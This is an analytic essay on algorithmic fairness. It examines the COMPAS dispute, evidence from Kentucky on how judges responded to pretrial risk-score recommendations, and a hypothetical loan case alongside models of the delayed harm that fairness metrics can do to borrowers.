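After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may wait for trial at home, and on what terms. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Many courts have adopted risk scores so that such decisions depend less on money and judges' hunches. The judge still makes the decision, so a score's effect depends on how the judge uses it.

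### The quarrel over COMPAS

Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of the 2016 dispute. In May of that year, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) recounts its finding that, among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe and several academics replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The score was calibrated, meaning that defendants labelled high-risk had a similar probability of reoffending whether they were Black or white. Both sides could be right, because a calibrated score generally has unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different base rates. This conflict is known as the impossibility of fairness.

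Both sides counted rearrests because they could not observe reoffending itself. Zhang points out that biased policing probably inflates the rearrest rate of Black defendants. The unequal base rates behind the conflict may therefore partly reflect police practice. Most studies of accuracy also include only defendants whom a court released, because nobody can know what the others would have done outside jail.

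Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Several objections would remain. Detaining people because of a prediction means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, and arguably fails to treat them as responsible for their own choices. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood burdens those who still live there, and scores may offer only a superficial fix for a system that needs deeper reform. Narayanan takes no side on whether preventive detention is legitimate, since the argument depends only on the weaker claim that equal error rates would not settle whether COMPAS was just.

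Narayanan argues that fairness can belong only to the whole decision-making system, made up of the court, the people it judges and the society around them. Looking for it in the algorithm is the "category error" in the title of Narayanan's chapter. Where software does part of the work, Narayanan calls such a system an *algorithmic bureaucracy*. Officials in these systems tend to work out what they value only while choosing between actual policies, as Charles Lindblom argued in a 1959 paper on public administration, and staff use their discretion when they carry out the policy. Technologists often imagine instead that officials set the goals, a model finds the best policy and the staff simply apply it.

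The charge of a category error is a little too strong, since a mistaken high-risk label can help put someone in jail. Narayanan's own textbook with Barocas and Hardt treats unequal error rates as a meaningful warning sign, though not as a constraint for engineers to satisfy. But the point about discretion can be tested, and there is unusually good evidence from Kentucky.

### Twelve questions and a recommendation

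Kentucky's tool was much simpler than COMPAS. From March 2011 to mid-2013, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed each newly booked defendant and filled in twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points, a conviction for felony escape 3, a missed court date 2, and the lack of a verified means of support 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the booking, the officer phoned a judge without the defendant on the call. The judge heard the risk level but not the point total, and decided in a few minutes.

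A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and no verified local address (2) scores 13, which is a moderate level. If the officer also cannot verify that the defendant has a job or someone to rely on, the score rises to 14 and the level to high. To verify the address, the officer had to use the defendant's phone to reach five people who could confirm it.

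A new state law, House Bill 463, took effect in June 2011, after the number of people behind bars had grown for a decade. It did not change how defendants were scored, but it recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation to release by giving the officer a reason, and the words "flight risk" were enough.

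The cut-off of 14 was ambitious, because about 90% of cases scored below it, while judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. According to Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Nothing in the twelve questions favours 14 over 4, so the choice of 14 was legislators' decision about how many people should have to pay for their freedom.

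Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study the law's effects, by comparing outcomes before and after it. In the first months, the share of defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reports. Judges then drifted back to their earlier practices, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared. The effect on detention was smaller. The share of defendants who got out before trial by any route, including by paying bail, rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Presumably many of the people the law spared from paying would have found the money and been released anyway.

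A comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of other changes. The bill was about 150 pages long and also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright dropped the cases that this change affected and used high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, the high-risk cases should show it too, but they show no such shift. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law, and found a similar relative increase.

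The law required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase might have come from the prediction rather than the recommendation. A revised version under the same title, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), addresses this by examining the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. It estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and it lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 30% and 40% for cases near the upper cut-off. A simpler check uses the roughly 7% of cases with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, where the judge could hardly have learned anything from the words "low risk". Release without money bail still rose in those cases by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

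### Who takes the blame

If the recommendation told most judges nothing new, they must have followed it for another reason. Albright's explanation is that it protected them from blame. People can see a judge's mistake when someone the judge released commits a violent crime, but not when the judge jailed someone who would have done no harm. Kentucky's judges are elected, and before 2011 they bore the whole risk of a release that went wrong, but afterwards they could blame the legislature.

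Albright supports this explanation with anecdotes. During New York's bail reforms, judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed six people, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. The explanation is plausible but still an inference. Judges may also have complied because they respect the legislature, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason, and the Kentucky figures fit those explanations too.

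Evidence from another institution suggests that the effect is not limited to Kentucky's judges. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains migrants, used software that could recommend release. Hausman found in a 2024 study, which Albright discusses, that the agency's release rate fell by half when it removed that option. ICE changed the software's predictions at the same time, so removing the option may not explain the whole drop. But the drop was large, and it shows that the same kind of change can increase detention as well as reduce it.

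### The same score in different counties

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way, although both groups had the same recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

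Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so there is little sign that the same judge followed the recommendation for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the law, whatever the defendant's race. Their response was about 4 points weaker for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of their defendants who were Black. More than half of Kentucky's counties have fewer than 5% Black defendants, while a handful have more than 30%, so differences between counties produced a racial gap across the state. Stevenson had found the same pattern: judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their practice more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

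Their reasons for doing so are less clear. Albright suggests that judges in mixed areas expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. But the link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis includes whether a county is rural, so something else about city courts could be the cause. The racial analysis also comes from the 2024 version of the paper, and the 2025 revision focuses on the recommendation itself.

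An auditor who looked only at Kentucky's scoring table would have found a modest disparity. Black defendants scored 6.4 on average and white defendants 5.3, mainly because Black defendants had more missed court dates, felony convictions and convictions for violence. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, describes several mistakes that lead researchers to miss such effects. One is the *framing trap*, which is to check a model without the people and institutions that turn its output into a result. In Kentucky, that would have meant missing almost two thirds of the gap.

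The *portability trap* is assuming that a tool that works in one setting will work in another. Even within one state, a recommendation that influenced rural judges had much less effect on urban ones. Results differ more between states. Zhang notes that New Jersey halved its pretrial population between 2015 and 2018 as it shifted to risk scores, while release in Kentucky barely rose. These differences matter because courts often adopt tools developed elsewhere. The Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, built its Public Safety Assessment from 750,000 cases, and dozens of jurisdictions have adopted it since Kentucky first tried it. A local study can establish whether the predictions hold in a new county, but not whether judges there will act on them.

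Selbst and colleagues also describe a *ripple-effect trap*, the mistake of forgetting that a new tool changes the habits and values of the people already at work. If Albright is right about blame, such a change happened in Kentucky. After June 2011, a judge who set bail for a moderate-risk defendant was departing from official advice and had to give a reason, neither of which was true before. A more lenient judge could now use that advice as an excuse.

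### Was the score neutral?

A defender of the tool can reply that all of this is about judges. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson attributed white defendants' larger gains to regional differences in how judges responded, not to the risk assessment being more biased than judges' own discretion. If all judges had complied, the gap would have been about a third of its actual size. On this argument, the score was neutral, and the remedy is to leave judges less room to ignore it.

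Much of this is right. Changing the twelve questions would have done little to reduce the larger part of the gap, and the table of points is not to blame. It cannot consider an excuse or make an exception, so it is no more a social agent than a speed bump. Legislators set the cut-off, and judges decided when to override it.

But differences between judges cannot fully explain the gap among low- and moderate-risk defendants, because it opened only when the recommendation arrived, and those judges were already in office and using the scores they had. Explaining the gap requires both the recommendation and the judges' uneven response to it, just as explaining a shooting requires both the person and the gun. Calling the table "neutral" is also too generous, because it would have produced a gap of 3.3 points even if every judge had followed it. Some of that gap may come from real differences in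 missed court dates and some from where police make arrests, and the score does not distinguish between them.

Kentucky has also tried the proposed remedy of taking the decision away from judges. Under a later programme, people arrested for low-level offences were released automatically without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial showed no statistically significant change. This shows that taking the decision away from judges can reduce detention, but it doesn't justify doing so everywhere. The programme could only release people, whereas an automatic rule for high scores would jail them without anyone hearing their case.

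### Green's answer: change what surrounds the score

Green accepts the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute but thinks researchers are wrong to stop at choosing between the two metrics. Green calls the usual approach *formal* algorithmic fairness, because it follows the principle of treating like cases alike and looks only at the moment of decision. A college that judges every applicant by grades and test scores satisfies this principle, even if Black pupils have had worse schools. Green's alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, draws on Anderson, Young and the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon. Green would judge a tool by whether it helps dismantle social hierarchies, in which one group treats another as inferior.

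In practice this means that reformers should reduce both the upstream inequalities that feed into the decision, such as unequal schooling or policing, and the downstream harm to people whom the decision goes against. Green presents the two together as an escape from the impossibility result, but only upstream reform could remove the conflict. The result depends on unequal base rates, so the conflict would disappear if upstream reform made the rates equal. With downstream reform alone, harmless members of one group would still be flagged more often, but being flagged would harm them less.

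House Bill 463 was a downstream reform of this kind because it changed what a moderate score led to, but not the scores themselves. It shows that such a reform can work quickly, and that its benefits can go disproportionately to the better-off group if nobody plans for the people who carry it out. Some pressures on courts also come from outside the scores, and equalising error rates would not remove them. *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that Kentucky's counties came to rely on daily payments for running their jails, which gave them a reason to add cells and to prosecute low-level felonies.

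The practical objection to Green is that a judge deciding a case by phone this afternoon cannot wait for schools to improve. Somebody still has to set a cut-off, and if people with high scores are treated more leniently, more of them may commit crimes before trial. Reformers can use Green's principle to decide which direction to push, but not where to set the cut-off.

In a survey that Narayanan describes, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even a short time in jail so bad that, by the researchers' estimate, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. Hypothetical choices are a weak basis for policy, and Narayanan grants that other methods might give different answers. But if the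 finding is even roughly right, the worry about accuracy is a stronger objection to detaining people based on a score than to Green's position.

### Zhang's answer: change the score

Zhang proposes lowering the risk scores of Black defendants. Zhang starts from Anderson's idea that people need certain basic capabilities to relate to one another as equals and participate fully in a democracy. Detention takes away some of these capabilities. Zhang argues that in an unjust society, the same decision to detain can do more damage to Black people and their communities than to white people and theirs, so a score that ignores this difference does not treat them as equals. Zhang makes the proposal conditionally, without defending risk scores in general, and allows that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

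One objection is that the adjusted scores would be less accurate, since Black defendants labeled moderate risk would be rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label. Zhang replies that the usual measure of accuracy is poor because it counts arrests, which reflect policing, and stops at the trial, even though jail itself seems to make people more likely to offend later. In a 2018 study that followed defendants for two years, those held for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, even after the researchers controlled for initial risk.

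These replies are fair, but they only support making the scores more accurate. If biased policing has inflated a group's scores, lowering them by the right amount corrects the error, and someone who cares only about accuracy should welcome it. Nobody knows the right amount, and it probably varies between police districts. Only the argument about capabilities justifies setting a score below a person's true risk, and it has to be defended without relying on these replies.

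Zhang's scheme also faces an objection about equal treatment. Mayson holds that a single threshold for all defendants is essential to risk assessment. Under Zhang's scheme, two people with the same record and the same true risk could get different recommendations because one is Black and the other white. Zhang can answer that identical treatment is not equal treatment when its effects differ so much. Yet race is only a rough guide to how much detention will harm a particular person. A white single parent about to lose a job may have more to lose than a Black defendant with savings and no children. Kentucky's officers already asked whether a defendant worked full-time or was the main carer for a child, so a court could weigh the likely harm to each defendant directly.

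Relational equality is itself a reason for caution, because a public rule that gives Black defendants a discount could encourage the stereotype that they are more dangerous than their scores indicate. That would worsen what Anderson calls a hierarchy of esteem. American antidiscrimination law would also generally bar proposals that give up calibration to help a disadvantaged group, as Green notes.

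In Kentucky, lowering Black defendants' scores until both groups received the lenient recommendation equally often would have removed the 3.3-point gap in recommendations. But most of the 9.3-point gap arose after judges received the recommendations, and the judges who saw the most Black defendants were the least likely to follow them. Some of these judges might have discounted the new scores even more once they learned of the adjustment.

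## A loan that passes a fairness test and harms the borrower

Kentucky's judges often departed from the algorithm's recommendation, but a lending algorithm can harm people even when everyone follows its output and the applicant gets the loan she asked for. Kasirzadeh invents such a case to argue that fairness metrics, as researchers now use them, cannot address structural injustice. Computer scientists had already calculated when a loan that satisfies a fairness metric leaves borrowers worse off, and their work helps show how much of Kasirzadeh's criticism a distributive theory could accept.

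### Mandy's case

Mandy is a low-paid worker raising two children alone in a city where a large technology company is expanding. The company's well-paid employees buy up homes, rents rise, and some poorer workers end up in shelters or sleeping in parks. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. Other landlords are doing the same, so she cannot find a home she can afford, and she applies for a bank loan. The bank now allocates loans with an algorithm, thanks to the same technology company. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans for residents, and its in-house ethicists propose that the algorithm satisfy the equal opportunity metric. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Kasirzadeh expects the loan to help Mandy briefly but leave her worse off, because she will accumulate debt instead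 of paying the loan off quickly.

Kasirzadeh adopts Young's full definition of structural injustice, in which many people, acting mostly within accepted rules, produce social processes that threaten large groups with domination or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes give others power over those groups or a wide range of opportunities. Young's idea of a structure includes rules, routines, resources and physical things such as buildings and roads. In Mandy's city, landlords charge what the market will bear, new employees buy homes and the council lets the company grow. None of them needs to have broken a rule or wished her harm.

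The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The loan algorithm satisfies a metric of distributive fairness.
2. Mandy needs the loan because of a structural injustice, to which the company behind the algorithm contributes.
3. The loan leaves that injustice in place and will probably make her worse off.
4. A fair allocation has real moral weight only if it tackles the sources of the injustice as well as its effects.
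5. So satisfying the metric does not make the system just, and anyone judging its fairness must also consider power and social structure.

The second step is complicated because Young distinguishes structural injustice from wrongs that people can trace to one person or one powerful institution, yet Kasirzadeh calls the company's effect on living conditions the key cause. If so, Mandy may have an ordinary complaint against the company. Still, the company could not have priced her out without the landlords and the council, and Young's account of responsibility is more about changing such processes in future than finding a culprit.

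The third step is a prediction about an invented person. Equal opportunity concerns only the share of eventual repayers whom the bank approves, not how much it lends them or how many loans go to people who will not repay. If Mandy cannot repay, her loan is a mistake that does not affect the metric. But Kasirzadeh does not say what Mandy spends the money on, and if it helped her buy a flat in a rising market, she might end up better off.

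The fourth step is the weakest. Relieving harm is worthwhile even when its cause continues, as when a doctor treats people poisoned by a factory that is still running. Kasirzadeh supports the step by claiming that distributive solutions concern outcomes and so inherently cannot stop long cycles of inequality. But some distributions change what happens next. If the city gave tenants ownership of their buildings, the next rise in property prices would make them richer instead of driving them out. The argument doesn't need this step, because the first three are enough to show that an allocation can satisfy a metric, do harm and leave an injustice untouched, which is already a serious criticism of the company's announcement.

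Mandy's reliance on credit is realistic. Atkinson (2021), a law professor, told the US Senate's banking committee that credit has become an important part of American social provision, especially for low-income workers, women and African Americans. Atkinson argued that its burdens fall unequally and widen gaps in wealth. Ondersma's *Borrowing Equality* (2020), a response to Atkinson's article of the same name, takes up Atkinson's complaint that politicians praise borrowing as a social good but treat owing money as a personal failure. Counting loan approvals as benefits also treats borrowing as a good, and it leaves out the debt. *The Structural Injustice of Private Debt* (2017) explains the argument of the philosopher Lisa Herzog, who sees nothing intrinsically wrong with debt contracts. Herzog objects that when they go wrong, for instance because credit is too expensive or the borrower lacks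 information, they tend to go wrong for people who were already disadvantaged.

### The arithmetic of a harmful loan

Four years before Kasirzadeh's paper, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness metric. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If *p* is the chance that the borrower repays, the expected change is:

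75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Suppose the bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when the borrower defaults. Its expected profit is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, so it breaks even at *p* = 0.8.

When the probability of repayment is above 0.8, a loan is good for both sides on average. Between two thirds and 0.8, it would help the borrower but lose the bank money, so a bank interested only in profit refuses. Below two thirds, it is bad for both. A fairness metric can therefore help a disadvantaged group by making the bank lend to people between the two thresholds, and harm the group by making the bank lend to too many people below two thirds.

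An invented example shows how a bank might end up doing either. Group A has 100 members, 20 at each of five repayment chances: 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%. In group B, which is larger, 80% of members have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20% of A and 80% of B. Under demographic parity, the bank looks for the most profitable lending rate it can apply to both groups. The table shows how different rates affect A, assuming, as Liu and colleagues do, that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

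| Share of A receiving loans | Repayment chance of the last 20 borrowers added | Average score change for those 20 | Average score change across all of A | Bank's profit from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +9 | −20 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −3 | −60 |

When the bank raises the common rate, it loses money on A but earns money on B, so its choice depends on how large B is. If B has 150 members, the most profitable common rate is 40%, and group A does better than it would without the metric. If B has 300 members, the most profitable rate is 60%. Group A's average score still rises, but by less than if the bank had pursued only profit. If B has 500 members, the bank lends to 80% of both groups, and A's average score falls. A small minority is most at risk, because the bank will accept losses on a few bad loans to keep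 lending to the majority.

Equal opportunity is more cautious in this example. With 500 people in B, the bank would lend to 60% of A. That reaches 44 of A's 56 expected repayers, or 79%, and the bank makes more money by holding B to the same 79% than by lending to riskier members of A. But Liu and colleagues prove that neither metric is always better, and that either can produce improvement, stagnation or decline. If a disadvantaged group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones, equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend to fewer of the group's members than it would if it sought only profit.

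The researchers then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. They set the Black group at 18% of the population and counted a default when someone left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking had similar effects on the group, and neither lowered its average. When a default lost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, so that it broke even only at a repayment chance of 91%, none of the three policies lowered the Black group's average. A bank that cautious turns away many people whom a loan would help, so applying a fairness metric can do more good.

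These results come from simulated loans based on real credit scores. The researchers chose the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, a loan would help on average at any repayment chance above one half, and demographic parity would look less dangerous. A credit score is also a crude measure of how someone's life is going. The group's average can rise while some of its members suffer. In the best row of the table, about 8 of the 40 borrowers in A, possibly including Mandy, should still default and lose 150 points each.

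The reassuring result for profit-seeking banks also depends on an assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that a bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to benefit from a loan, because the bank risks the whole sum and earns only interest. But some lenders pass that risk on, and *The Structural Injustice of Private Debt* recounts how banks profited from risky home loans before the 2008 financial crisis by repackaging and selling the debts. A lender that loses only as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan would break even at a 50% chance of repayment, so seeking profit alone would lead it to make loans that hurt borrowers on average.

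A fairness metric is more likely to help if a bank underestimates how many members of a disadvantaged group would repay, because the bank then lends to too few of them even by its own standard. So demographic parity could be a good rule for that bank even if it would be a bad one for a bank with accurate scores.

Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the metrics. A bank could maximise the disadvantaged group's expected gain in score while limiting how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would lend to 40% of A and forgo 10 units of profit. This rule is still distributive, but it is based on how loans affect people rather than how many people get them.

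### Borrowers who come back

Liu and colleagues study only a single round of loans. Later researchers followed borrowers through repeated applications, often using the idea of *performative prediction*, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. The 2024 survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* treats delayed impact as one example of this.

Some of this work makes avoiding long-term harm a design requirement. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that limits the chance of returning a model with unfair long-term effects. The user sets the limit and needs enough data on how past decisions affected people.

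The user also has to decide which long-term effect matters. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a lender dealing with two groups whose members apply less often after repeated refusals. A lender trained for equal opportunity met the metric early and then behaved as if it had been trained only to maximise profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised differences in the groups' average wealth, the wealth gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit.

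That is a good argument for judging a lender by borrowers' later wealth, but the simulator leaves out Mandy's problem. Borrowers in it lose no wealth when they default, so extra lending can help but not hurt them. Liu and colleagues' main result depends on the damage a default does. The simulator therefore cannot show how much lending would be safe.

Fairness may also cost a lender less than it first appears. On Liu and colleagues' figures, a loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying costs the bank nothing and raises the applicant's credit score by 30 points, on average, so it may turn a marginal applicant into a profitable one. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies when this makes a fairer policy better for both sides. One rule, which the paper calls Rawlsian, aims to improve matters for the worst-off group and never lowers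 any group's acceptance rate. Under this rule, if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than refusing them would, a bank that gives fairness enough weight ends up with lower losses and a fairer result than one that gives it little. A rule that equalises the groups may also make the bank refuse more people from the better-off group, so the bank benefits only if it gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the better-off one.

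Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a bank judges itself by how accurately it sorts applicants, its results can improve because borrowers are doing worse. Someone who has become almost certain to default is easy to classify. Better results after a fairness reform therefore don't show that the reform helped anyone other than the bank.

Competition can also make a parity rule backfire. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews work by Fu and colleagues in which such a rule can leave everyone worse off, including the group it is meant to protect, because it gives firms less reason to invest in accurate models.

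A lender's decisions also limit what it can learn, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tests a training method for this problem in a simulated lending market. The method was as fair as a comparison program that had access to every applicant's true outcome.

The problem is worse when the system produces nearly all of its own data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends an officer to one of two neighbourhoods each day. The model works like a bowl of red and black balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits that neighbourhood, and a crime found there adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other. Visits in proportion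 to crime would send the officer to the second neighbourhood about 52% of the time. But each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, which makes the next visit there more likely, and in the long run the officer goes nowhere else. In the model, officers discover crime at its true rate, so the loop does not depend on prejudice. Including residents' own reports weakens the loop without removing it, but the paper also shows how to adjust the software's input so that it learns the true rates. An audit of how such software divides police time cannot accept the crime records without question, because the software helped to produce them.

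### Judging the path as well as the result

In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks draw on results like these to criticize the usual tests of fairness as *static*, because they rely on a snapshot of past data, and *local*, because they consider one decision-maker at a time. This criticism builds on *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, in which Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) compared fairness metrics to theories of justice that begin by describing a perfectly fair world. Someone who knows only how far a situation is from that ideal may not know how to improve it. Two banks with the same gap in approvals may need opposite reforms, for instance if one underestimates a group's ability to repay and the other already lends to too many people who will default.

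Because consequences are hard to predict, the political theorist Jon Elster thinks institutions should instead remove known sources of bad decisions, such as prejudice, and then largely accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues agree that procedures matter, but point out that people still have to look at outcomes to know when to overrule a procedure. They propose judging the whole *trajectory*, the course events take after an intervention, and discuss three things to look for.

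Timing also matters. A policy that quickly reaches a decent result may be better or worse than one that slowly reaches an excellent result, depending on who suffers in the meantime. Mandy's city could build cheap homes, but they would take years, and she needs somewhere to live this month. A loan might be defensible as a way to house her until the homes are built, but not as a substitute for building them.

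Another consideration is robustness, or how well a policy works when conditions change. A loan that helps Mandy only if she keeps her job, interest rates stay low and rents stop rising is fragile. A rent subsidy that rises with rents would protect her in more situations. The paper's own example is a simulation by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton in which only some firms adopted a version of demographic parity in hiring. The benefits were smaller than the number of participating firms would suggest. More robust versions of the rule made the workforce more segregated, because disadvantaged applicants gathered in the participating firms and others went elsewhere.

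Fazelpour and colleagues also want people to examine how a trajectory is described and by whom. The technology company would probably chart loan approvals, while a tenants' association would chart rents and evictions, and might notice that the loans helped people bid against one another for the same few flats. Choosing what goes into the model is partly a choice of values, so Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different aims.

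Their approach is better at catching mistakes than at settling disagreements. They deliberately offer no general rule for weighing harm to people now against benefits to others later, so a housing official who accepts everything they say must still decide whether to approve Mandy's loan.

### Two distributive replies

Most of these criticisms concern what happens to people's money, homes and opportunities over time, which a theory of distributive justice can also consider. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) develops such a theory from Rawls, who applied his principles to the *basic structure* of society. This structure consists of society's main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy, and how they fit together. Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that sociotechnical systems now make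 up this structure, so the principles apply to the algorithms in them.

Gabriel gives two grounds for this. The first is what Rawls called *background justice*. Many individually fair bargains can add up to great inequality, until some people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer them. Just institutions keep correcting for this. Gabriel argues that algorithms now influence whether those institutions succeed, because algorithms use people's past choices to determine what credit, insurance or services they can get next. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observed that a credit score marking someone as a risk raises the price of their loan and so makes them more likely to default, whereas an engineer's study of a bridge does nothing to the bridge. The second ground is that these systems profoundly affect people's life chances.

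In Mandy's case, this theory is much stricter than an equal opportunity metric. The bank and the company would have to justify the system to the public in terms that people with different values could accept, and their own commercial aims would not be enough. They would also have to consider Rawls's difference principle, the rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Gabriel takes this to mean comparing the system with other possible designs and choosing the one that most benefits them. The company also could not build whatever it liked and leave the government to compensate the people who lost out, because some inequalities, including damage to people's self-respect, are easier to prevent than to repair with money.

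A loan that leaves Mandy worse off fails this test without any appeal to Young. But the test is hard to apply to a single lender, because Rawls meant the difference principle for institutions taken together. A cautious bank in a city with plenty of public housing might be part of a better arrangement for the poorest than a generous bank in a city with none. Comparing designs for the loan algorithm would not reveal this, so applying Gabriel's theory also requires looking beyond the algorithm.

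Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, keep fairness metrics but limit their role. Theories of distributive justice usually specify what each individual should get, while most fairness metrics compare groups. The paper connects the two in two steps. People first choose a theory and check how far each person is from what they ought to have under it. Since no real system gets this exactly right, they then use a fairness metric to check whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups.

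The choice of theory matters because equality is sometimes a bad goal. Hertweck and colleagues imagine ten people who each need five units of food to survive but have only forty units between them. Equal shares of four would kill them all, but unequal shares could save eight. In Mandy's city, people might decide that everyone should have enough money for a secure home. An evaluator would first measure how far each household falls short of that amount, then check whether single parents fall short more often. Hertweck and colleagues also compare the benefits and harms of decisions rather than the share of favourable decisions, so a loan that ruins the borrower would count against the system.

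In a footnote, they agree with Kasirzadeh that satisfying a metric does not prove that a system is just. But they use "structural injustice" more narrowly than Young, to mean an unfair pattern of shortfalls that an evaluator can find in a system's data. This makes the idea measurable, but an evaluator might learn from the data that single mothers lack secure homes without learning that the company selling the loan software had helped to drive up the rents.

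### Too small a scope, or the wrong thing to measure

Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics are too narrow because they examine a single decision by a single institution at a single moment. A separate criticism is that distribution is the wrong thing to examine, however large the scope.

The loan case strongly supports the charge that the metric's scope is too narrow. The metric covers approvals but leaves out the repayments, the rents and the company's part in raising those rents. But an account of who gains and who loses would include all of these if it covered a longer period and more effects. Even Kasirzadeh's evidence that the loan fails Mandy, who ends up with more debt, is a fact about distribution. Liu and colleagues detect the same kind of failure by following credit scores, and Gabriel can condemn it with Rawls's principles.

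A wider scope raises the question of how much to ask of the people who build the model. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, describe two extremes. "Maximalists" want to build a just society instead of a just algorithm, while "minimalists" want engineers to concentrate on performance and leave social costs to policymakers. Lazar and Stone hold that a predictive model must meet a standard of justice separate from that of the decisions people make with it, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it. In Mandy's case, engineers could be responsible for a model that predicts badly for single parents without being responsible for the city's housing. This seems a sensible division of work, but it leaves nobody responsible for noticing when loans based on an accurate model are harming borrowers, so the bank or a regulator would have to do that.

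The case gives much less support to the charge that distribution is the wrong thing to examine. To test it, we need a version in which Mandy's share improves and something is still wrong. Suppose the company buys her building and lets her stay at half the old rent, but can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Ten years later she has savings and a home, and is better off than before the company arrived. She may also have learned not to join protests against it. Young's definition covers this threat of domination, which would remain even if the company never used its power.

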